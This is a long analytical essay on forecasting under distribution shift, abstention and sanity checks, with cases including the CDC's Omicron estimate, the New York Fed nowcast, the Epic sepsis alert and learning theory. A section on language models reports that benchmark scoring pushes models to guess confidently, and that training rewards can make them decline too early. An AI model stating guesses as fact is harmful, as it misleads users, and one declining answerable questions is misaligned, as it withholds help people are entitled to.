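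Tomorrow's error will be the tenth. If nothing distinguishes tomorrow from the other nine days, each of the ten errors is equally likely to be the largest, so there is a one-in-ten chance that tomorrow's error will be larger than 20 and fall outside the interval. For the same reason, nine past errors can't support a 95% interval of any finite width.

The guarantee holds even when the program predicts poorly, because its large errors produce wide intervals that still contain the outcome at the promised rate.

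The method requires the data to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the days is equally probable. A new epidemic breaks this condition. If it brings in 30 more patients a day than the program predicts, most outcomes will fall outside the interval, because the interval is based on nine errors from days before the epidemic.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If one day in ten is unusual, intervals that contain the true value on every ordinary day and miss it on every unusual one still have 90% coverage.

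*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes an earlier correction that gives more weight to past errors from conditions that have become more common. It could help the bank whose customers started buying online, if the bank knew how much the mix of purchases had changed. But it works only if the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, so it would not have helped a Covid screening rule based on loss of smell.

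### Intervals that widen after a miss

Gibbs and Candès developed a method that makes no assumption about how the world changes. It adjusts the intervals after each outcome, using the update rule

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, such as 10%, and αₜ is the miss rate the method uses to build the interval at step t. The term errₜ is 1 if that interval missed and 0 if it contained the outcome, and γ determines how fast the method reacts.

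Gibbs and Candès mostly used a γ of 0.005. With a target of 10%, a miss then lowers αₜ by 0.45 percentage points and widens the next interval, while a hit raises αₜ by 0.05 points and narrows the next interval. Nine hits cancel one miss, so αₜ stays level when the intervals miss exactly 10% of the time.

If αₜ falls below zero, the method returns an infinite interval. This cannot miss, so αₜ has to rise again. Because αₜ can never drift far below 0 or above 1, hits and misses have to balance in the long run. Gibbs and Candès proved that after T steps, the miss rate differs from the target by at most

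(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ)

where α₁ is the starting value. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent has chosen to defeat the method.

The long-run guarantee can take a very long time to become tight. If α₁ is 10% and γ is 0.005, the bound after T forecasts is 181/T. After 1,000 forecasts, the miss rate could still be 18 percentage points from the target. With weekly forecasts, it would take about 170 years to guarantee a miss rate within two points of the target. Raising γ to 0.05 shortens this to about 18 years, but the width of the intervals then varies more from week to week. These are worst cases, and coverage usually settles much sooner.

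The method can meet its guarantee even when none of its intervals are useful. Suppose conditions change so much that every finite interval misses. With a γ of 0.005, the method gives 23 wrong intervals in a row before αₜ falls below zero. From then on, about nine in ten intervals are infinite and the rest are wrong. Coverage approaches 90%, but every correct interval is infinite and as useless as the hospital's "between 0 and 100%". In practice, the method can also use recent errors to build its intervals, which makes such an extreme case unlikely.

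*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the original because it holds only on average over the whole stream of data.

The method did well in Gibbs and Candès's own tests. One test used data from the 2020 presidential election, when *The Washington Post* predicted county vote totals with a conformal method. Eastern counties report before western ones, so the early results are not a random sample of all counties. Gibbs and Candès ordered about 3,000 counties by time zone and predicted Joe Biden's votes in each. The coverage of the ordinary 90% intervals dropped sharply whenever the count reached a new time zone, while the coverage of the adaptive intervals stayed near 90%.

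Gibbs and Candès also predicted how much share prices would fluctuate. The ordinary intervals failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, but the adaptive ones did not. However, they measured coverage over two-year windows, in which 50 misses are normal, so two weeks of frequent misses at the start of a crisis would hardly have affected the measured coverage.

The method also needs prompt feedback on whether its predictions were right. Gibbs and Candès list delayed outcomes as an open problem. For the variant hub, the delay is 90 days. Even if the CDC had learned the true share each week in December 2021, two misses would have lowered αₜ only from 5% to about 4%, and by then Omicron would have largely replaced Delta.

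### The New York Fed's GDP nowcast

Sometimes an institution turns off the whole model. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York started a weekly nowcast of American GDP growth in April 2016 and suspended it in September 2021. The nowcast used a dynamic factor model, which assumes that a few hidden forces drive many economic indicators. Each new data release changed the estimate according to how far it differed from the model's forecast.

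Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023) explain in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* that extreme swings in the pandemic data had made the model difficult to estimate. The suspension came about 18 months after the first lockdowns. That delay makes sense if the problem was estimation, because the extreme months of 2020 stayed in the data used to fit the model long after the economy calmed down.

The bank relaunched the nowcast on 8 September 2023. The new model lets the size of normal fluctuations change over time and adjusts for outliers. It also has a "COVID" factor, active only from March to September 2020, that absorbs movements many indicators shared in those months. The bank now publishes ranges meant to contain the official figure with 50% and 68% probability.

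To test the new model, the New York Fed reconstructed what the model would have estimated in 2020, using only the data available each week. In early May, after the April figures showed a loss of 20.2 million jobs, the model's estimate for the second quarter fell to −143.1%. Like GDPNow's estimates, this is an annual rate, but it is impossible if taken literally, because an economy can't shrink by more than 100%. Even if it is read as four times the quarterly change, it implies that the country lost 36% of its output in three months, when the actual loss was about 9%.

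The estimate recovered to −36.6% by the end of the quarter, fairly close to the first official figure of −32.9%. But the 68% range was only 2.8 points wide and did not include the official figure. For the third quarter, the final estimate was 24.9% and the first official figure was 33.1%. The error was about six times the distance from the estimate to the edge of the 68% range.

The New York Fed treats the replay as evidence that the model is flexible. The replay does show that the model could recover from an absurd estimate within weeks. However, that estimate would still have been published, with a range that didn't reflect how wrong it was. The test also favored the model, because nobody in April 2020 could have built a factor set to switch off in September.

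The public went without about a hundred weekly estimates over two years. Nobody seems to have measured how much harm this did, and people could turn to other nowcasts. The investment firm Fulcrum (2023), which runs one, said that several of the New York Fed's new features, including a way to detect outliers, had first appeared in Fulcrum's own research in 2017. Fulcrum had an interest in saying so, but if it is right, some of the methods needed to repair the model were available four years before the suspension.

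### A hospital's sepsis alert

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals use, calculates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid patient, because nurses had reported getting too many.

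*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the number of alerts three weeks before and three weeks after Covid arrived. The proportion of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had 35% fewer patients, and those who remained were sicker on average. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence alone would have raised the proportion to about 14%. But the number of alerts also rose, from 953 to 1,363 a day.

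Wong and colleagues did not check how many of the alerts were correct. The model may have flagged Covid as sepsis, or it may have correctly identified patients who were getting worse. More than a quarter of the Covid patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Even a correct alert might not have helped much, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial infections.

Pausing the alerts probably did little harm, because the model had not been very useful before the pandemic. In an earlier evaluation at the same hospital, 7% of hospital stays involved sepsis. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the model missed two-thirds of these patients despite producing alerts for 18% of all patients, so only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. Only 7% of sepsis patients had been flagged by the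 model but missed by clinicians.

University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other conditions in very sick patients. If so, the model was probably least accurate in the spring of 2020, when it was producing the most alerts.

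Wong and colleagues do not say when Michigan turned the alerts back on, or whether they had changed. They do recommend that hospitals be able to assess and disable such systems quickly. Staff also need to know when a system is off, because it looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong.

### Why language models guess

A language model can decline by answering "I don't know", but the tests that developers use to compare models usually give that answer 0 points, the same as a wrong answer, while a right answer earns 1. In Chow's rule, k is then 0, so a model gets the highest expected score by always answering.

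Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models continue to state falsehoods confidently in large part because tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. For example, a model that does not know someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. Over 365 such questions, a model that always guesses earns about one point and gives about 364 wrong dates, while one that admits its ignorance earns nothing. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

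"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a falsehood. Letting a model search the internet does not remove the incentive to guess, because when the search fails, guessing still scores better than "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question. The model would be instructed to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, because a mistake loses 9 points. The penalty for a threshold of t is t/(1 − t), which is Chow's rule solved for the penalty. (Kalai and colleagues give a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) With the threshold stated, a single model could adjust its behaviour to do best under both small and large penalties. Otherwise, a bold model will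 do best under a small penalty and a cautious one under a large penalty.

The argument shows that developers have an incentive to train models that guess, but not how many errors result from it. Models also acquire errors earlier in training, before anyone grades their answers. Kalai and colleagues note that the best models rarely produce outright nonsense, so most of these errors are plausible. Abstention would therefore mainly remove false statements that readers could not have spotted themselves.

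Developers can change the rewards in training without waiting for the benchmarks to change. *TIAR* (2026) cites an experiment in which a reward that distinguished between right answers, wrong answers and abstentions reduced hallucinations by 19.1%. But *KARL* (2026) found that fixed rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer can teach a model to give up too early. At the start of training, a model may get a difficult question wrong every time it answers. Declining then earns a higher reward, so the model learns to decline and stops making the attempts from which it could have learned the right answer. *KARL* observed this in a fairly small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and the problem may matter less for models that know more before this stage of training.

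Developers can also state in the prompt how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions will be scored, or train a separate system to decide which answers to release. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reviews these approaches and concludes that earlier results don't show which will work best for a given model and training budget.

### How often models decline now

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a factual benchmark that deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so k is 1. It also reports a "hallucination rate", the proportion of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. The rest are questions the model declined or answered only partially.

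In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model on this benchmark, but its hallucination rate was 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. When it did not know the answer, it almost always gave a wrong one. By spring 2026, Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, had measured hallucination rates as low as 17%.

The autumn 2026 results are in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, with 68% right, but Carbon had the highest net score. The published figures are enough to work out how the two leaders differ:

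| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 |

Ordinary grading would put Fable first, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument. Carbon scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half the credit for a right one. If the penalty were nine times the credit, Fable would score about −130 and Carbon about +15. Fable might well decline more often if the question stated such a penalty, but this benchmark's results cannot show whether it would.

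The figure for Google's models fell from 88% to 11% in a year. The comparison isn't exact, because the new version of the benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy, but that can hardly explain such a large fall. The results don't show what Google changed in training.

Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it must have declined or only partly answered about half of the questions or more. Its net score was no higher than Fable's 46, which at that hallucination rate means it got at most about 48% right.

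Abstention probably does less to prevent occasional slips on easy questions, because a model has little reason to decline them. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam tests whether models get easy questions right every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best score was 92.4%.

### What people use instead

Chow's rule, in its simple form, gives a score of 0 when the system declines to answer. But people who get no answer often still have to make a decision, and they may turn to a worse source than the system that declined.

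Suppose their next source is right with probability q, and they act on what they find there. Silence then has an expected score of q − k(1 − q), and the system should answer whenever

p − k(1 − p) > q − k(1 − q)

This simplifies to p > q, and k disappears. However harmful mistakes are, a system that is 70% likely to be right should answer if people would otherwise rely on a source that is 60% likely to be right. If they would otherwise ask a specialist who is right 95% of the time, the system should decline even when it is 92% likely to be right.

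The sepsis alert was easy to give up because clinicians already caught most of the cases it caught. Whether to give up a language model's answers is harder to judge. Someone who asked Argon 100 questions, then took every one it failed to answer correctly to Fable, would get at least 20 right answers and at most 22 wrong ones from Fable. Whether those answers are better than none depends on how the person uses them.

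In the CDC's case, publishing no new estimate of Omicron's share might have been worse than publishing 73%. If it had withheld its new projections on 20 December 2021, the latest official figure would have been the 2.9% it had published three days earlier, which was even further from the later estimate than 73% was.

This comparison assumes that readers would have taken the old number as current. The CDC could have withheld the estimate and explained that Omicron was doubling every few days, that the newest samples might not be representative, and that the old figure of 2.9% was already far too low. Hospitals would not have had an exact share to plan around, but they would have known to prepare for a rapid rise.

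## What has been proved about answering always and never absurdly

Better engineering would have prevented many of the failures so far, so they do not prove that the three demands conflict. A theorem can prove more because it covers every possible method, including those not yet invented. But it depends on assumptions that real systems usually meet only in part.

### Learning in one setting and predicting in another

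Suppose a clinic wants a program that decides from a blood reading whether a patient is ill. All its past patients had readings between 0 and 50, and all were healthy. Then patients with readings between 50 and 100 start to arrive. The past data fit the rule that everyone is healthy and the rule that everyone above 50 is ill equally well. If the program calls a fraction s of the new patients ill, its error rate is s if they are all healthy and 1 − s if they are all ill. These two rates add up to 100%, so the program is wrong about at least half of the new patients in at least one of the two cases. More past data or a better program would not change this.

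Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general version of this. Their learner receives inputs with correct answers from the old conditions, but only inputs from the new ones. They examined three assumptions that people had hoped would make learning possible:

- The correct answer for any given input stays the same (covariate shift).
- The old and new inputs have similar distributions.
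- Some rule in a known, simple class has a low error rate in both the old and the new conditions.

The clinic's problem satisfies all of these except similar inputs, and Ben-David and colleagues proved that the others are not enough. For any ε above zero, they constructed a pair of old and new conditions with the following property. For every learner, however much data it has, there is a fixed labelling rule under which some simple rule has a combined error of at most ε in the two conditions, but the learner has at least a 50% chance of being wrong on at least half of the new inputs.

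Similar inputs are not enough either if no simple rule works in both conditions. Suppose the past patients had odd readings from 1 to 99 and were all healthy, while the new patients have even readings from 0 to 98. The shares of the two groups that fall in any range of readings differ by at most two percentage points. But the new patients could all be ill, and no one could tell from the data. The assumptions allow this case, although no real disease behaves this way.

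Learning does work when the inputs are similar and a good shared rule exists. For any rule in the class,

error in new conditions ≤ error in old conditions + d + λ

where d measures how different the inputs are, and λ is the lowest combined error that any single rule in the class can achieve in the two conditions. If the three terms are 3%, 2% and 1%, the error in the new conditions is at most 6%. The clinic can estimate d by comparing readings, but it can't measure λ without correct answers for some of the new patients. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that methods which transform the data until old and new inputs look alike can reduce d while increasing λ.

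A common remedy is to give more weight to the old examples that most resemble the new inputs. Ben-David and colleagues show that this can help or hurt, and that it may be impossible to tell which from the data. In a version of their example, past readings are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and everyone is ill except those between 70 and 90. The program can only choose a cut-off, below which it calls patients ill. Its best choice is 70, which is wrong only for the 10% of patients above 90. If all the new patients are above 90 and ill, this cut-off is wrong about all of them, and reweighting removes every error. If the new patients are all above 90 but healthy, the original cut-off is right about all of them, and reweighting makes the program wrong about every one.

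No method can guarantee that a system that must always choose between two answers will do better than a coin toss in new conditions, unless someone supplies correct answers from those conditions or makes an assumption that the data can't confirm. For the CDC in December 2021, the correct answers would have had to come from a representative sample of the latest week's cases.

### Why abstention makes the difference

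If the clinic's program is allowed to decline, it can refuse to classify readings above 50, and its error rate is then zero whichever rule is true. The proof of impossibility depended on the two error rates adding up to 100%, which they do only if the program has to answer.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a general method. The program receives n labelled examples from familiar conditions and n unlabelled inputs from new conditions, which can be anything. It first fits a rule that makes no errors on the familiar examples. Then it looks for another rule in the class that agrees with the first on all the familiar examples but disagrees on more than a fraction ε of the new inputs. It declines to answer wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more such rules.

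This works because the correct rule is one of the candidates. If the program's answers were wrong for more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, the correct rule would disagree with them that often, and the search would not have stopped. The program also rarely declines familiar inputs, because it never declines the familiar examples it was given. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

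Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program answers wrongly on at most 2ε of future inputs from the new conditions and declines at most ε of familiar ones, if

ε = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n

Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for cut-offs and 2 for intervals. For intervals, with 10,000 inputs of each kind and δ set to 5%, ε is about 13%, which is a weak guarantee. With a million of each, ε is about 1.5%, so at most about 3% of new inputs get wrong answers.

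The program needs the new inputs before it can decide where to decline. Suppose illness corresponds to some unknown interval of readings, and all the past patients were healthy. The interval could then be in any gap between two past readings, and declining in every gap would mean declining almost everyone, including ordinary future patients. But if 200 new patients fall into a single gap, the program can decline that gap. If it declines every gap with more than k new patients and calls everyone else healthy, it makes at most k errors, because the interval lies within one gap.

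A rule based only on the model's confidence in each separate input can't do this. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an adversary who finds one confident mistake can repeat it.

The guarantee has several limits. If conditions change so much that the new inputs look nothing like the old ones, the program may decline nearly all of them. The guarantee also requires that the correct answers stay the same, which was not true of loss of smell as a sign of Covid, and that the class contain a perfect rule. If even the best rule in the class is wrong for a fraction η of inputs in both conditions, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and refusals below roughly √η. For example, if η is 1%, that limit is about 10%.

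Eliminating errors also takes far more examples than making them rare. Goldwasser and colleagues cite Kivinen's 1990 result that programs required to make no errors and seldom decline to answer need exponentially many examples, even for a class as simple as rectangles and even when conditions don't change.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Many systems train only on familiar data and then try to recognise unfamiliar inputs one at a time. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) worked out when this is possible. They call detection learnable if a detector's expected loss approaches that of the best available rule as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every kind of unfamiliar data it might meet.

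The simplest obstacle is overlap. Suppose familiar readings are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and unfamiliar ones from 5 to 15. If 10% of incoming readings are unfamiliar, the best rule accepts everything below 10 and makes errors on 5% of all readings. If 90% are unfamiliar, the best rule rejects everything above 5 and again makes errors on 5%. Swapping the rules raises the error rate to 45% in both situations. The training data contain only familiar readings, so they are the same in both situations, and a model can't learn from them which rule to use.

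Fang and colleagues proved that if familiar and unfamiliar data can occur in any combination, detecting unfamiliar data is not learnable for any class of models that offers at least two ways of dividing inputs into accepted and rejected.

A detector can still fail when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Suppose familiar readings are between 0 and 10 or between 20 and 30, unfamiliar ones are between 12 and 18, and the detector can accept only one continuous range. It can accept all the familiar readings or reject all the unfamiliar ones, but it can't do both. The best compromise again depends on how common the unfamiliar readings are. Fang and colleagues proved that this kind of problem affects every class of rules with a finite VC dimension, provided that for each input the class contains a rule that rejects it, and that there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept.

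Fang and colleagues also found cases where detection is learnable. If the inputs are bounded and there are only finitely many possible distributions of familiar data, detection is learnable exactly when, for each distribution, a single rule comes close to the best possible performance both at accepting the familiar data and at rejecting every kind of unfamiliar data that might accompany it. This condition can hold when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the training images in content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

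Biased sampling is an extreme case of overlap. If laboratories sequenced probable Omicron samples first in December 2021, each of those sequences looked just like one from a randomly chosen Omicron sample. A detector that tested sequences one at a time could not have picked up the bias.

### Testing a whole batch

A program can instead test a whole batch of new inputs and then accept or reject all of it. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) require that, with high probability, if the program accepts the batch, its error rate on the new inputs is at most ε. They also require that it accept with high probability if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs.

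Suppose the clinic's past data show that the cut-off for illness is between 49.8 and 50.1. The program then only has to count how many new patients have readings in that range. If fewer than 1% do, it can answer for everyone with an error rate below 1%, however much the rest of the distribution has changed. If 30% do, it should reject the batch.

This is harder when each patient has many measurements, because checking whether two distributions are the same can then take exponentially many samples. Klivans and colleagues therefore compare only certain summaries of the data, such as averages, variances and correlations, which are enough to certify some kinds of rule. For other kinds, certifying the answers is much harder than learning the rule. For example, with d measurements per patient, known methods can learn a convex region in time that grows roughly like 2^√d when conditions stay the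 same, but any program that also has to certify its answers needs time that grows like 2^d.

The original definition also allowed a program to reject a batch because of a tiny, harmless change, which would be a serious problem for an agency that publishes every week. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) therefore requires the program to accept the batch whenever the change is below a set tolerance.

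Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that if the program can assume nothing about the training data, rejecting whole batches is about as hard as deciding which inputs to decline. A program that rejects a batch must have found some difference between old and new inputs, and their method strengthens that difference until the program can use it to decide which inputs to decline.

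One consequence is that certifying even a flat boundary between two categories is at least as hard as a problem that had gone decades without an efficient solution when the paper was written. But the paper also shows that a program can learn flat boundaries efficiently, and decline where it should, if it can ask for the correct answers to inputs of its own choosing before the new data arrive.

Developers use a rougher version of the same idea. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes a test that trains a second model to disagree with the deployed one on new data. If the second model disagrees much more often than it could on familiar data, the test reports a harmful shift. The test works without correct answers for the new data, so it can't detect a change in the correct answers themselves.

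### Valid output without full range

A program that generates text has far more possible outputs than one that classifies patients, but it can choose which of them to produce. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study this as a game. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as all the valid sentences. An adversary secretly picks a language from a possibly infinite list of candidates and reveals its strings one by one, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the algorithm must produce a string from that language that has not yet appeared. It gets no feedback on whether its outputs are valid.

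Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm can, for every such list, produce only valid outputs after some finite number of steps. This was surprising because Gold and Angluin had already shown that, for most interesting lists, no algorithm can reliably work out which language the adversary picked.

One example uses whole numbers instead of sentences. Each candidate language is a sequence with equal steps, such as 2, 5, 8 and so on, and it may continue in one direction or both. Suppose the adversary reveals 7 and 12. Every candidate that contains both also contains 17, 22, 27 and so on, so the algorithm can safely produce those without determining whether the language is every fifth number or all the whole numbers.

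But the algorithm can't safely produce everything in the language. Suppose the adversary reveals 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The language could be all the integers from 0 up, so an algorithm that aims for the full range without errors must eventually settle on exactly those. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the algorithm settles on the integers from −1 up. Then the adversary does the same with −2, and so on forever. The language is actually all the integers, but the algorithm keeps returning to a range that leaves out most of the negative ones. If it included them from the start, it would be wrong whenever the language did start at 0.

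Longer lists need a more careful method than picking the first candidate that fits the data. If the true language is the even numbers but "all whole numbers" comes earlier on the list, no example will contradict the earlier choice. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm searches more of the list at each step and favours candidates that are contained in all the earlier ones that still fit. Eventually it uses only the true language or a subset of it. The subsets may keep shrinking, so the outputs can come from an ever narrower part of the language.

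In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that this loss of range is usually unavoidable. They call a generator consistent if, as its training data grow, the probability that it can produce anything invalid or already seen approaches zero. It has breadth if the probability that it can produce every unseen valid string approaches one. If no algorithm can identify the languages on a list in Gold and Angluin's sense, no generator of a very broad type can have both properties. This type includes any program that writes one word or word fragment at a time, as language models do. For programs whose range eventually stops changing, the result holds even if they are allowed to miss a finite number of valid strings.

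Without the demand for breadth, the problem can become trivial. Kalavasis and colleagues mention a model that only outputs "I am a language model", which is always true but, like the hospital's "12%", of little use. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm does better because it has to keep producing new strings, but its guarantee doesn't cover how varied or useful those strings are.

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that consistency and breadth are possible together, for any list of candidates, if the training data also include invalid strings labelled as invalid. In the example with whole numbers, a label marking −1 as invalid would show that the sequence had to start at 0.

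### Calibrated models and rare facts

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala ask how often a model must state falsehoods even when its training data contains no errors. Suppose a model learns from true reports of what people ate for lunch, and 20% of new reports describe meals that were not in the training data. A calibrated model, in their sense, generates each kind of statement about as often as it really occurs, so about 20% of its statements must also describe meals that were not in the training data. If there are 999 equally plausible false statements for every true one, nearly all of those statements will be false.

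The 20% is called the missing mass. Statisticians usually estimate it from the proportion of reports that describe something mentioned only once, which is why the result mainly concerns rare facts. *Innovation* (2026) restates the theorem: a calibrated model's rate of false statements roughly equals the missing mass, with an error of order Kn/|U|. Here n is the number of training examples, |U| is the number of plausible statements not in the training examples, and K is a limit on how many statements are true.

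The theorem is less general than the paper's title suggests. In the lunch example, K/|U| is about 1 in 1,000, so the bound is uninformative once the number of training examples, n, reaches about 1,000. Kalai and Vempala remove the dependence on n by assuming that all unseen statements have the same expected probability, and that the training data do not make some unseen statements much more likely to be true than others. These assumptions are reasonable for lunches, but not for arithmetic, where a model can work out a sum it has never seen.

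A more basic objection is that nobody has to use a calibrated model. A program that repeats facts from a correct database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood. It is not calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, because it never generates a new fact. So the theorem shows that falsehoods are unavoidable only for models that imitate the full variety of true statements, and developers can train a model to give up some of that variety.

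### Invalid is not the same as absurd

The generation theorems treat all invalid outputs alike. A wrong claim about what someone ate for lunch and a negative number of patients are both errors, but a reader can reject only the negative number on sight. Obvious nonsense is therefore probably easier to prevent than falsehood in general, because labelled examples of invalid output remove the conflict that Kalavasis and colleagues found, and absurd outputs are the easiest to label. This argument is informal, and the labels can go out of date. In 2019, for example, a reader would have labelled three million new unemployment claims in a week as absurd.

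An output can also be valid by itself but absurd next to an earlier one, like the baseball odds that rose after a strike. In the generation theorems, each string is valid or invalid on its own, so the theorems don't cover contradictions between outputs.

The impossibility proofs also rely on worst cases. Ben-David and colleagues choose the labelling rule to defeat a learner they already know, but real labelling rules do not usually depend on the learner. A method with no guarantee can work well for years, as the CDC's regression did for most variants. The positive results need assumptions that new conditions often break, such as the assumption that correct answers never change.

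Kleinberg and Mullainathan's adversary can reveal valid strings in a misleading order but can never present an invalid string as valid. The CDC's situation in December 2021 was probably similar, with genuine sequences arriving in a misleading order. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm will eventually recover from such an order, and the CDC's estimates improved as more sequences came in. But the theorem sets no limit on how long recovery takes, and the CDC had to publish an estimate every week.

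## What a human check can catch, and what it costs

Mowshowitz thought the CDC had published the 73% estimate without anyone checking whether it made sense. He was guessing from outside the agency, but a check would have taken only a few minutes and used figures the government had already published.

### The missing Delta cases

In the estimates of 20 December, Delta's share of cases fell from 87% to 26.6% in a week, as Fox News reported. If the total number of cases stayed the same, Delta cases must have fallen by 69%.

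Readers had good reason to think the total was about the same. The CDC's *Interpretive Summary for December 17, 2021* (2021) gave an average of 122,297 new cases a day, up 1.5% in a week. The White House's *COVID-19 Press Briefing* (2021) from the same day gave 119,546, down 1.4%. The share of positive tests had slipped from 7.4% to 7.2%, though this apparently covered 3 to 9 December, before the week in question.

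A 69% fall in a week means Delta cases halved about every four days. If one infection leads to the next in about five days, each person with Delta was infecting fewer than half a person on average. Nobody had reported a change in behaviour that could explain this.

The two estimates are also averages over whole weeks. If Omicron's log-odds followed a straight line through them, its share would have risen from roughly 44% on Sunday 12 December to 91% the following Saturday, so most of Delta's collapse would have happened within six days.

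Two days later, the White House reported that cases had risen after all, from 119,282 a day on 7–13 December to 149,331 a day on 14–20 December. The increase makes the 73% estimate slightly less absurd. The table applies these daily figures to the three estimates of Omicron's share in the week ending 18 December, assuming that Delta made up 87% of cases the week before.

| Omicron's share | Omicron cases a day | Delta cases a day | Change in Delta |
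|---|---|---|---|
| 73.2% (first estimate) | 109,000 | 40,000 | −62% |
| 22.5% (revised) | 34,000 | 116,000 | +12% |
| 40.6% (later) | 61,000 | 89,000 | −15% |

The general method is to work out what an output implies for something that other people have measured separately, then check whether the figures are consistent. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), did this with the revised estimate. In a post quoted in Popular Science's *Omicron isn’t overtaking Delta as quickly as the CDC thought*, he reasoned that if Delta was still so common, it might account for many of the patients then in hospital. Hospitals could test that by sequencing their patients' samples.

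The check works better for rejecting an estimate than for finding a replacement. The lower end of the CDC's interval, 34%, implies only a small fall in Delta cases. If a reviewer considers a weekly fall of up to 25% believable, the case counts of 22 December limit Omicron's share to about 48%, and the remaining range of 34% to 48% contains the later estimate. But the flat counts available on 20 December would have put the limit at 35%, below the later estimate. The revised estimate of 22.5% passes the check easily, even though it was about 18 points too low.

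### Objections to the check

Some people who discussed the estimate at the time thought the error was in the case counts rather than in the CDC's estimate. Virus levels in Boston's wastewater were rising about as steeply as they would have expected if Omicron had just taken over. Wastewater is useful here because it doesn't depend on who gets tested or which samples a laboratory sequences first. But Boston was a poor guide to the country, and perhaps even to its own region. According to Popular Science, the CDC still attributed more than half of New England's infections to Delta in the week ending 25 December, though this estimate probably understated Omicron too.

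Case counts also lag, because people take a few days to develop symptoms, get tested and appear in the records. This objection was partly right, since the seven-day average had reached 240,408 by 27 December, according to Fox News' *CDC significantly reduces estimate of omicron prevalence in US*. But even if case counts were a week late, the 73% estimate would imply that Delta cases had halved in a week. The later estimate of 40.6% would imply that Delta cases had risen by about 10%, which is much easier to believe.

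A more interesting objection was that the two variants might compete for the same people. If people who go to crowded places without masks catch whichever variant reaches them first, a faster-spreading variant could replace a slower one without much change in total infections.

Competition of this kind happens, but probably not that fast. If Omicron caused 109,000 reported cases a day and only one infection in five was reported, it would have infected about 3.8 million people that week, just over 1% of the population. To halve Delta's spread, those people would have had to include about half of everyone who would otherwise have caught Delta and passed it on.

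In hindsight, the estimate was nonsense, but "obvious" is a little too strong. To reject it, a reader had to look up the case counts, do the arithmetic and know roughly how variants compete. Some specialists doubted it anyway. The virologist David O'Connor thought it "seemed high" because it relied on relatively few sequences, according to Medical Xpress' *CDC lowers estimate of Omicron's prevalence in U.S* (2021).

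### Why a program can't easily do this

Part of the check is easy to automate. A program could multiply each variant's share by the number of cases and flag any variant whose cases had fallen by more than 60% in a week. It would have flagged the 73% estimate, but two weeks later it would also have flagged a much better estimate.

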